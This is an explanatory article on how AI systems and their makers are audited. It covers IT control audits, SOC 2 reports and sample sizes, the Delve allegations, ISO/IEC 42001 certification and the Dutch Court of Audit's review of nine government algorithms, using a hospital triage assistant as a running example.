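# Auditing of AI systems: IT audits, model testing and product certification

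## What an audit is, and the three practices AI auditing draws on

An audit is a systematic, independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Accountants audit financial statements, safety auditors visit factories and airlines, and certifiers audit how firms manage quality. AI auditing applies the same procedure to an AI model, a product that contains one, or the organisation that builds or uses it. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces most of the field's academic literature to a 2014 article called *Auditing Algorithms*. Since then, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have started to sell AI audits, and some governments have begun to require them. The word "audit" has also spread to activities that have little in common. Without agreement on what an audit involves, a company's claim that its system passed one is hard to check.

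### The parts of an audit

An audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion, and an auditor who is independent of the auditee (the organisation whose conduct, model or product is examined). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explains how these fit together in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to pursue an aim such as quality or security. ISO defines evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach a finding of conformity or nonconformity, then draws a conclusion after considering all the findings and the purpose of the audit.

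Suppose a company's rules require a second engineer to approve every change to its software. An auditor picks forty changes from last year's log and finds that three had no approval, which is a finding of nonconformity. For the conclusion, the auditor must judge whether three lapses in forty mean that the company has lost control of its software. The auditor checks only forty changes because time and money are limited. The 2018 edition of ISO's guidelines gave this as the reason audit evidence generally comes from samples.

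Accountants describe the same structure but focus more on the report's reader. In *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), an assurance engagement involves a practitioner who examines the information, a responsible party who answers for it, and the intended users of the report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party. Assurance here means the degree of confidence the conclusion gives those users. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

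Setting the criterion is difficult for AI systems. A client may want an auditor to confirm that a model is fair, but some definitions of fairness are incompatible. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of demographic parity, which requires favourable outcomes at equal rates across groups, and counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's outcome would stay the same if only their group were different. The auditor has no criterion until somebody chooses a definition, and evidence about the model can't settle that choice.

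### Internal, external and third-party audits

In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the maker nor the buyer of the thing being examined. "External" covers both second- and third-party audits, so an external auditor may still have an interest in the organisation. Under the definitions in *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), an outside consultant who performs an internal audit under the client's control is still doing first-party work.

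Regulators are hard to classify in this scheme. ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, while ISO/IEC gives regulators who protect consumers as an example of the second party, reasoning that they represent users. The third-party label fits better, since a regulator neither makes nor buys the product.

Internal auditors have access to more information, including internal documents, and can influence a design before it is final. But they also run a greater risk of colluding with the people they examine, and managers can ignore their advice if it threatens the business. External auditors' findings carry more weight, but these auditors may have access to a language model (a system that generates text) only through the interface that paying customers use. Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models need external audits, largely because competition between developers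 worsens internal auditors' incentives. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that outsiders discount internal audits because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results.

Publishing the results of an internal audit would solve part of that problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists four forms that AI auditing might take: internal auditing followed by public disclosure of some results, audits by an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions, audits entirely within government, and audits by private expert organisations. In the first form, the company still decides what to look for and, if it discloses only some results, what readers learn.

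### Evaluation, verification, validation, certification

People often use several related terms in place of "audit", and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a developer states that its model answers 94 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly.

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as giving it examination questions and counting the right answers. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the developer's figure for right answers, or whether a whole system meets its specification. Validation checks whether a system is fit for its intended use, such as advising nurses. A model can pass verification and fail validation, since good answers to examination questions may be weak evidence of how well it handles muddled accounts from frightened patients. ISO/IEC distinguishes the two partly by time, applying verification to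 past events or results already obtained and validation to an intended future use.

An audit can contain all of these, but it also has criteria that the parties fix beforehand and a conclusion that other people can rely on. The score of 94 per cent is neither a pass nor a fail until a standard, policy or law sets a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company to include both verifying the company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Evaluation" here covers the organisation as well as the model.

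Certification may follow an audit. It is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. When a manufacturer makes such a statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. "Conformity assessment" means any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. A certification, declaration or accreditation is not in itself a legal guarantee.

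### Three practices behind AI auditing

Mökander and colleagues argued in 2023 that three existing practices matter most for governing language models: IT audits, model testing and verification, and product certification. Their reason is that one company trains a general model and many others adapt it for purposes the first may not have foreseen. Examining a single application comes too late to correct how the developer gathered training data, and tests of the model alone can't cover every way it will be used.

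| Practice | Subject | Question | Usual evidence | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT audit | An organisation's processes for building and running technology | Are the organisation's controls adequate, and do they work? | Policies, logs, approval records, interviews | A report with findings and recommendations |
| Model testing and verification | A computational model | What does the model do, and does it meet its specification? | Test results, benchmark scores, mathematical proofs | Measurements, a list of failures, or a proof |
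| Product certification | A product, usually before sale | Does the product meet the legal and technical requirements? | Technical documents, laboratory tests, inspections | A certificate, or a refusal |

A control, in the first row, is an activity meant to prevent or detect a failure, like the second engineer's approval.

Of the three practices, only the IT audit is an audit in the full sense. Engineers who test a model often work for its maker, and many of their tests measure a property without setting a threshold for passing. Certifiers apply fixed criteria, but they also make decisions that can keep a product off the market. Mökander and colleagues therefore borrow methods from these practices and combine them into audits of the developer (governance), the model, and the applications that others build on it.

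They also answer the objection that auditing applications would be enough. They grant that some risks arise only in use, but say a developer still has to take precautions against foreseeable risks at the stages it controls. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model or the system around it.

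### The accountants' inheritance

The IT audit descends from the financial audit, whose modern form began with Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from a British investigation of the audit market, recounts how a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone investigated fraud by company promoters and recommended regular, audited accounts. The Act required directors to prepare a "full and fair" balance sheet and gave auditors the right to inspect the books. Shareholders had to appoint at least one auditor, but the Act did not ensure that the auditor was independent or competent, and its audit provisions proved ineffective. Parliament made audits optional in 1856 and compulsory again for most companies in 1900. The law did not restrict the work to people with recognised professional qualifications or special experience until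 1948.

By then the courts had settled how hard an auditor must look. The auditors of the Kingston Cotton Mill had relied on a trusted manager's valuation of the stock and failed to detect a fraud. In 1896 the judges excused them because they had no reason to be suspicious. An auditor, said Lord Justice Lopes, is "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". AI auditors face a similar question whenever they rely on a developer's figures. Brundage and colleagues want the most demanding audits of AI companies to be able to rule out deception as well as error, which is a stricter standard than the judges set in 1896.

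Financial auditing moved closer to what IT auditors do now in the 1980s. Until then, Mökander writes, auditors mainly checked past transactions against a baseline. With risk-based auditing, they began to examine the organisation's processes and what might go wrong in future. Clients came to expect advice on business risks as well as an opinion on the accounts. This shift is important for software audits because auditors may learn more about future failures from how a company approves and tests changes than from a list of past failures.

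### The other "audit study"

Social scientists use "audit study" to mean a field experiment, often on discrimination, in which a researcher randomly varies one characteristic of otherwise similar people or applications and observes how others respond. Mökander gives the example of a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers have since applied this kind of test to algorithms. The employers in such a study do not ask for it and often do not know about it, and the researcher usually hopes to expose a wrong. A professional auditor, by contrast, works with the auditee's cooperation and produces "comfort", a term Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. A claim that someone audited an algorithm can refer to either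 practice, so it is worth checking which one is meant.

### Compliance or risk, before release or after

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares an organisation or system with existing rules. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works to find and control what could go wrong. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues argued that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about language models, because standards had yet to emerge and rules for one sector fit poorly with a model used across many. The second reason still holds, but the first has weakened since the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As Verma and colleagues describe, the Act contains requirements on risk management, documentation and logging that an auditor can use as criteria.

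Risk audits don't fit easily within the definition of an audit, though. ISO/IEC expects the requirements to be in place before the audit starts, but no one can write a requirement against a danger no one has thought of. One option is to audit how an organisation looks for risks and responds to them, using a standard for that process as the criterion. The requirements can then be set beforehand, but a company may search diligently, satisfy its auditor and still miss the danger.

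An audit before release can prevent harm, but the auditor has to guess how people will use the system. After release, auditors can monitor a system continuously, or examine it once or at intervals. New York City's law on hiring software, for example, lets an employer use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year.

A year may be too long for language models. A finished model's numbers stay fixed unless someone trains it further, but developers replace versions, rewrite the surrounding software and attract new kinds of users. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

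### An example: the triage assistant

A small firm sells hospitals a triage assistant, a program that takes a description of a patient's symptoms and suggests how urgently staff should see the patient. The firm buys access to a language model trained by a large developer, adds its own instructions and screens, and sells the result under its own name.

An IT auditor would ask whether the firm and the developer have adequate controls over how they build, change and monitor their systems. A model tester would ask how the language model responds to descriptions of symptoms, and how often it understates the urgency. A certifier would ask whether the assistant, as a product for use with patients, meets the requirements for sale to hospitals.

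## How an IT audit tests an organisation's controls

IT auditing began with accountants, who had to learn how to check a company's books once the company kept them in a computer.

### Auditing around and through the computer

General Electric was probably the first company to run its accounts on a computer, in 1954. For about a decade, auditors mostly worked "around" computers. They compared the input documents with the printouts and ignored the programs, which few of them could read. Smaller computers spread in the mid-1960s, and auditors began to write their own software to examine clients' data. Auditing "through" the computer means checking the programs and stored records, for instance by entering test transactions whose correct results the auditor already knows.

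From 1964, managers at the Equity Funding Corporation of America booked insurance policies that did not exist, which raised the share price. A whistleblower exposed the fraud in 1973, and the audit firm Touche Ross then needed two years to confirm that the policies were false. The case showed why auditors needed to do more than compare one company printout with another, since a match only establishes that the company's records agree with each other.

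After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of listed companies. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4*, Section 404 of the Act requires a company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and its independent auditor to report on that assessment. Since companies keep their accounts in software, auditors had to test controls over the software too.

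### General and application controls

General controls apply across all of an organisation's systems. Access controls limit who can log in and what they can change. Change management covers how new code reaches the live system, including who must test and approve it. Operations controls cover the daily running of the machines, such as scheduled jobs and the response to failures. Backup controls ensure that staff can restore data after a loss.

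Application controls cover the input, processing and output of a single program. In the triage assistant, an input control might reject a record that lacks the patient's age. A processing control might check that each response from the language model goes into the right patient's file. An output control might block any answer that isn't one of the hospital's urgency levels.

Application controls depend on general ones. A simple automated check works the same way every time unless someone changes the program, so an auditor can test it a few times and rely on it for the rest of the year. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the American standard for auditing listed companies' financial-reporting controls, auditors can generally treat an automated control as lower risk if the relevant general controls are effective. If any engineer can alter the live program without approval, a successful test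 in March is weak evidence that the check still worked in June.

Auditors often take their criteria for judging controls from COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and Related Technologies), which ISACA, an association of IT auditors, first released in 1996. COBIT divides the governance and management of technology into five areas: directing it from the top, planning, building, running, and monitoring. It describes the processes in each area, with their objectives, activities and performance measures, and provides a scale for rating each process's maturity. The objectives are broad, so each organisation chooses how to meet them. For example, an organisation might keep changes to its software under control by requiring a second engineer's approval. The auditor then judges whether that approval is enough to meet the objective.

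### The steps of an audit

AS 2201 concerns financial reporting, but IT auditors work through much the same steps when the subject is security or reliability.

Auditors first decide which controls to test. They ask what could go wrong and give the most attention to the areas of highest risk. The PCAOB does not require them to test every control. They can skip a control if it merely duplicates another, or if its failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. At the triage firm, a faulty change to the language model's instructions could make the assistant understate urgency for thousands of patients, so the auditor tests change management but leaves out the meeting-room booking system.

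In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one item through the whole process, using the same documents and systems as the staff. The item might be a change to the assistant's instructions, followed from an engineer's request through testing and approval to release. At each important point, the auditor asks the people involved what the procedure requires of them. The auditor also asks about other cases, and an engineer might explain that urgent fixes take a different route, which the written procedure omits.

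The auditor then tests the control's design by asking whether it would prevent or detect the failure if competent people with the right authority followed it exactly. If the firm's system lets engineers approve their own changes, the control fails on design even if every record shows an approval. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, lists whether people can approve or test their own work among the points that auditors of service companies should check.

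A well-designed control may still fail in practice, so the auditor also tests how it operates. The PCAOB ranks four methods by the evidence they usually yield, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. To inspect documents for the approval rule, the auditor would check the records of past changes for a second engineer's approval dated before release. To perform the control again, the auditor would review a change independently and see whether the approval was justified. Tests that cover a longer period give more evidence, and the PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

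The auditor then grades any deficiencies. Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether an error has happened. Several small deficiencies can add up to a serious one, and another control that would catch the same error can reduce the severity. The most severe grade is a material weakness, and a company with even one cannot claim effective control over its financial reporting. Auditors must grade every deficiency they find, but the PCAOB doesn't require them to search for any less severe than a material weakness, so a company can receive a clean opinion and still have many lesser deficiencies.

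The report gives the auditor's opinion. If the company has restricted the auditor's work, the auditor must either decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

### SOC 2 reports

The triage firm isn't a listed company, and its hospital customers are more concerned about patient data than about its accounts. They would probably ask for a SOC 2 report. System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports are a family of reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) established in 2011. For these reports, licensed accountants examine companies that handle other organisations' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, so that each customer doesn't have to send its own auditors. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that SOC 1 covers controls that bear on customers' financial reporting, while SOC 2 can cover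 security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

A SOC 2 report contains the company's description of its system, a statement by its managers, and the auditor's opinion. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists each test with its result. A firm could obtain a favourable Type 1 opinion on an approval rule it wrote only days earlier, so a customer such as a hospital needs a Type 2 report to find out whether the firm's engineers follow the rule.

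The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes an October 2026 draft that would merge overlapping criteria and add points on AI governance and model monitoring, among other subjects. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a separate draft on how companies should describe their systems.

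### How many records to check

Auditors usually test a control over a period by checking a sample. If the control requires changes to be approved, an exception is a change without proper approval. The auditor chooses a tolerable exception rate, p, and a confidence level, C, then works out how many changes to check if they will accept the control only when the sample contains no exceptions.

Suppose the true exception rate is exactly p. A change picked at random then has a probability of 1 − p of being properly approved, and the probability that n such changes are all properly approved is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the auditor's risk of seeing a clean sample from a control that is failing at the rate p. With confidence C, that risk must be no more than 1 − C:

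(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence and a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, so the auditor has to check 59 changes. Stricter requirements, especially a lower tolerable rate, raise this number quickly.

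| Confidence | Tolerable rate 10% | Tolerable rate 5% | Tolerable rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 95% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 99% | 44 | 90 | 459 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of changes, so a sample of 59 is enough whether the firm made 2,400 changes or 240,000, provided that the sample is random and a small fraction of the total.

Say the triage firm made 2,400 changes last year and the auditor checks 60 of them. If all 60 have proper approval, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the exception rate, p, is below about 4.9 per cent. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Up to about 117 of the year's changes could still be unapproved.

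Now suppose one of the 60 lacks approval. The auditor needs the rate at which a sample would contain no more than one exception only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ + 60p(1 − p)⁵⁹ = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no exceptions and the second is the probability of exactly one. The solution is about 7.7 per cent, or roughly 184 changes, so one missing approval has raised the bound well above the tolerable 5 per cent.

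To allow for one exception at the same confidence and tolerable rate, an auditor needs to plan a sample of 93 changes from the start. If the auditor plans for 60 and adds 33 only after finding an exception, the control gets two chances to pass and the real confidence falls to about 93 per cent. The reason for the missing approval also matters. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control can have some deviations, but an engineer who deliberately bypassed the rule is more worrying than one who forgot to record an approval.

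Sampling finds common failures more reliably than rare ones. If 24 of the firm's 2,400 changes (1 per cent) lacked approval, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about 55 per cent of the time. The same sample would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of including a single malicious change. These figures hold only if the auditor samples from a complete list of changes. An engineer who bypasses the approval system may leave no entry in it, so the auditor should sample from the record of changes made to the live system and then look for the matching approvals.

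### When the controls work and the output is wrong

The hospital would learn little about the assistant's advice even from a perfect result. Suppose a second engineer approved all 2,400 changes, including one that made the assistant understate the urgency of chest pain in older women. If the engineer read the new instructions and saw nothing wrong before approving them, the control still operated as the firm designed it.

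Financial auditors have some protection against this problem. The PCAOB requires them to audit the financial statements together with the controls, so they also examine the output, though they can do less of this when the controls are good. A SOC 2 report on security doesn't include a comparable examination of the output. Adding the processing integrity criteria would cover controls over whether the system processes data completely and accurately, but the auditor would still be testing the firm's controls. Someone else would have to measure how often the assistant misjudges a patient.

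### Narrow scopes

A company that blocks an auditor's work partway through should lose the auditor's opinion, but it can avoid the conflict by choosing a narrow scope at the start. SOC 2 is voluntary, and the company decides which system the report covers and whether it covers anything beyond security. The triage firm could obtain a favourable report on just the website where hospitals manage their accounts. The rules also allow a company to leave out an outside supplier's controls if the report discloses this, so the firm could exclude those of the developer that supplies its language model. A hospital that reads only the opinion might believe that the auditor had examined the whole service.

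### Templated evidence and the Delve case

An auditor who inspects documents relies on them being genuine. Software vendors now sell tools that can save a lot of work by connecting to a company's systems and collecting evidence for a SOC 2 examination. Some also supply ready-made policies and refer clients to accounting firms. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy quoted practitioners who feared that promises of reports within weeks or even hours were pushing auditors to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports that were identical except for the client's logo.

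In March an anonymous employee of a client company made much more serious allegations against one vendor, the American start-up Delve. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed a leaked set of 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. In 493 of them, the section where each company describes its own system contained the same sentence about security software. The auditor's tests and conclusions were the same in all 259 Type 2 reports. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had supplied a description of its business. deepdelver also alleges that Delve's platform offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

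Similar descriptions prove little, since small software companies often rent the same cloud services and buy the same security tools. The identical test results are harder to explain. According to deepdelver, all 259 reports stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had had no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer. Even if each company had only a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer during the period, independently of the others, the odds that all 259 kept every customer would be about one in 700 billion. In the reports, auditors also cited the lack of cyber incidents as their reason for not testing whether clients had cyber insurance, which they could have checked by reading the policy. One client claimed that its report covered all five SOC 2 subjects when the auditor had tested only security.

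Delve denies the allegations. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reports that the founders blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Delve also maintains that its templates are only starting points, according to Observatorio Global's summary of TechCrunch reporting. The company nevertheless offered clients free re-audits and said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network. Templates would explain identical drafts but not identical final reports, and deepdelver found that several published reports matched their drafts except for the signature.

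The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* services page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It has also changed its advice to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, reviewers may select about five engagements led by different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm never adapted its work to each client, the engagements do not meet professional standards. A hospital with only the triage firm's report could not make that comparison, because SOC 2 reports go to a restricted set of readers.

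## IT audit methods applied to organisations that build or use AI

An auditor can follow the same steps when a company's technology includes AI, but needs records of more than code changes, because people can change what an AI system does by editing its training data or written instructions.

Suppose one of the triage firm's screens is a small model that the firm trained on old hospital notes to flag possible heart attacks. The auditor then has to examine the firm's controls over both this model and the language model it rents.

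### The controls and the evidence for them

The auditor first needs an inventory of every model in use. *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit* (Piazzi, 2024) starts by identifying all the models and then assesses their risks to decide which to audit, so a model missing from the inventory is never tested. To check that the inventory is complete, the auditor should look for models in other records, such as bills from model providers and searches of the firm's code, and confirm that each one is listed.

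Data provenance records show where each dataset came from, what permission the firm had to use it and how the firm prepared it. The auditor can pick some notes from the training set, trace them to the hospital that supplied them and read its agreement with the firm. In guidance that ISACA published in 2024, Varun Prasad of the accounting firm BDO also asks auditors to check that preparation did not make the data less complete or accurate. If the triage firm dropped every note without a recorded age, it may have removed many patients who arrived unconscious. The auditor could detect this by counting each kind of patient before and after that step. The firm can't produce provenance records for the rented language model, so the auditor can only check what the developer discloses and what the contract obliges it to disclose.

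For each training run, the firm should record the versions of the code and data, the settings, who started the run, and a digital fingerprint of the resulting model. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if the file does. If the live model's fingerprint matches one in the records, the auditor knows which run produced it. The heart-attack screen is small enough for the auditor to retrain it and compare the results. Retraining a large language model would cost far too much, so its auditor has to rely more on the records.

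These logs should include models that the firm discarded. Suppose the firm trains 20 versions of its screening model, each right in 90 per cent of cases, and tests each on a separate sample of 400 cases. The best-scoring version will probably score about 93 per cent by luck alone. An auditor who sees only that version's record will overrate it.

The firm's instructions to the language model, known as a prompt, need approval just as code does, because one added sentence can change the advice to every patient. The auditor checks changes to live prompts and models as they would changes to code, and looks for a test result dated before each change. According to Prasad, someone with the authority to answer for the decision should approve a model's release, and a colleague's approval after a code review is not enough. An outside developer may also update a model without renaming it. The firm can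 guard against this by using a fixed version, if the developer offers one, and logging which version produced each response.

If the firm requires models to pass tests before release, the evidence should show that the firm set the pass mark before seeing the results and tested the version it released. Records of blocked releases are especially useful. If there are none, the auditor can submit a deliberately bad model in a test environment and see whether the process stops it. Prasad also wants a written policy on adversarial testing, in which testers feed a system misleading inputs to make it fail, and evidence that the firm fixed the problems the testers found.

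After release, the auditor examines which measures the firm monitors, what level triggers an alert and how staff responded to past alerts. Incident logs, like inventories, can be incomplete, and an empty log could mean either that the assistant never failed or that nobody checked for failures. The auditor can therefore take complaints from hospitals and check that the log records each serious one, along with its cause and the correction.

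### Should IT auditors examine the algorithm?

In *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ISACA initially advised IT auditors to examine the governance of AI and the connections between systems, and to leave algorithms to model specialists. ISACA compared AI with cloud computing, which auditors had learned to audit without inspecting every network protocol.

The white paper departs from this division in its example, which applies a COBIT practice on tracing business information to its source and proposes audit trails detailed enough to explain every AI decision. The auditor would then ask whether a decision seems appropriate given the inputs and the use. For a triage assistant, that takes medical knowledge and many test cases. Such an audit trail is also hard to provide, because a log can record a language model's input, version and output but not why it gave that answer.

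Prasad's guidance for ISACA calls the auditing of algorithms essential. One of his examples is the hotel search site Trivago. Australia's competition regulator found that the site's ranking favoured hotels that paid higher commissions. Checking approval records alone might not have revealed this. Piazzi also includes a stage for auditing the algorithm, with checks on fairness, reliability and security.

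ISACA now offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit, separate from its general credential for information systems auditors. This suggests that it no longer considers general IT audit skills enough for auditing AI. But in 2026 ISACA still told auditors, on its web page for the 2018 paper, that they shouldn't feel the need to audit algorithms.

Within an audit team, an IT auditor can check that the company tested the right version of the system and acted on the results, while a specialist judges whether the tests were any good. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes direct assessment, in which auditors test the system themselves, from indirect verification, in which they examine the company's own tests and procedures. Direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification can be more efficient for a company with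 its own audit team.

### An internal audit procedure from 2020

Indirect verification works only if the company has done careful work for the auditor to examine. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed a procedure for that work in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). It has five stages, which an internal team completes before release:

1. **Scoping:** The team reviews the product's intended use against the company's ethical principles and considers whom it might harm.
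2. **Mapping:** The team works out who is involved in building the product and interviews them.
3. **Artifact collection:** The team gathers documents, including descriptions of the data and the model.
4. **Testing:** The team looks for failures and judges how serious they are.
5. **Reflection:** The team weighs the results against the principles and plans how to reduce the risks.

The paper illustrates the procedure with imaginary products, such as a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. It therefore gives no evidence that an internal team could stop a real company from releasing a profitable but harmful product.

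By 2022, Raji and other co-authors were working on third-party audits. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits*, internal audits are still useful because an external auditor can examine the documents that an internal team produces.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can have an outsider certify how they manage AI under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in 2023. The outline in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* includes monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and an assessment of each AI system's impact on matters such as safety and fairness. The impact assessment for the triage assistant would cover patients, who have no say in whether the hospital uses it. The firm would have to consider what happens when the assistant understates urgency and which patients are most at risk.

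The company also assesses its AI risks and writes a statement of applicability. The compliance-software vendor Hyperproof explains in *ISO 42001 paving the way forward for AI governance* that this statement records which of the standard's reference controls the company has included and excluded. Two companies with the same certificate may have excluded different controls, so a hospital should ask for the statement as well as the certificate.

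The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers (NABCB), sets out the rules for the audit. It combines ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of any management system, with ISO/IEC 42006, ISO's July 2025 supplement for AI.

In stage 1, the certifier studies the design of the management system and decides whether the company is ready for the full audit. LRQA, a certifier, says in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* that this visit usually takes two days. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major nonconformity, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan. If the certifier can't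 verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit in each of the first two years, and recertification follows in the third. On these visits, auditors review changes, complaints, internal audits and earlier nonconformities, but they need not examine the whole management system again. They normally agree the dates with the company in advance, though they can make unannounced visits to investigate complaints. Companies must report major changes to the management system without delay, but the triage firm could replace its language model several times between visits without changing that system.

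### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in IT or data protection and at least one year related to AI systems, as well as 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. One year of AI experience is little preparation for judging a difficult safety test, so an auditor with only that minimum would rely heavily on the rest of the team. For a transition period of up to two years after 2025, the standard lets prospective team leaders count information-security audits in place of AI ones.

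The final draft of ISO's standard bases audit time on the number of people involved in the life cycle of a company's AI systems, then adjusts it for other factors. In *Calculating headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 audits*, the audit firm Sensiba advises companies to add up the hours of people who work on AI part-time and not to omit support teams. Certifiers may divide the required time among the auditors but may not reduce the total. Headcount is a poor measure of possible harm, because a firm of a dozen people can sell a triage assistant to hundreds of hospitals. It also becomes a worse measure of the auditor's workload as AI writes more of a company's code.

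To limit conflicts of interest, certifiers may not advise the companies they certify on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name. Auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions.

A company may tell the certifier that some records, such as source code or raw data, are too sensitive to show. The certifier must decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit may not go ahead until the company arranges access.

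Even a thorough audit under these rules covers only the organisation's management system. Like a SOC 2 report, the certificate is not direct evidence that any of the organisation's models is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the organisation to label products, processes or services, and the general rules forbid putting the certification mark on a product.

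### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, has examined individual algorithms as well as the organisations that run them. It published a framework for this in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and used it in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, and includes ethical questions in all four areas.

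The Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine algorithms in current use, chosen because they had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of improper use. In its full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Court warns that a sample chosen this way does not represent government algorithms in general. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | Use of the algorithm | Type | Result |
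|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Judging medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Met requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matching traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Data exchange | Met requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flagging welfare payments to check | Data exchange | Met requirements |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Awarding housing benefit | Decision tree | Weak IT controls |
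| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension claims | Decision tree | Weak IT controls |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assessing claims for Covid support | Risk model | Weak IT controls |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking for earlier registrations | Search function | Several failures, including unclear duties after outsourcing |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checking passport photographs | Image recognition | Several failures, including unclear duties after outsourcing |
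| Police | Predicting where and when incidents will occur | Learning algorithm | Several failures, including no check for bias |

The Court classed only the last two as technically complex. Both failed, as did four of the seven simple ones. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which an IT auditor could find out without knowing anything about AI. Simple algorithms can still have large effects. In October 2022 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the system containing the housing-benefit rules calculated €15.8 billion of benefits a year for 5.7 million households.

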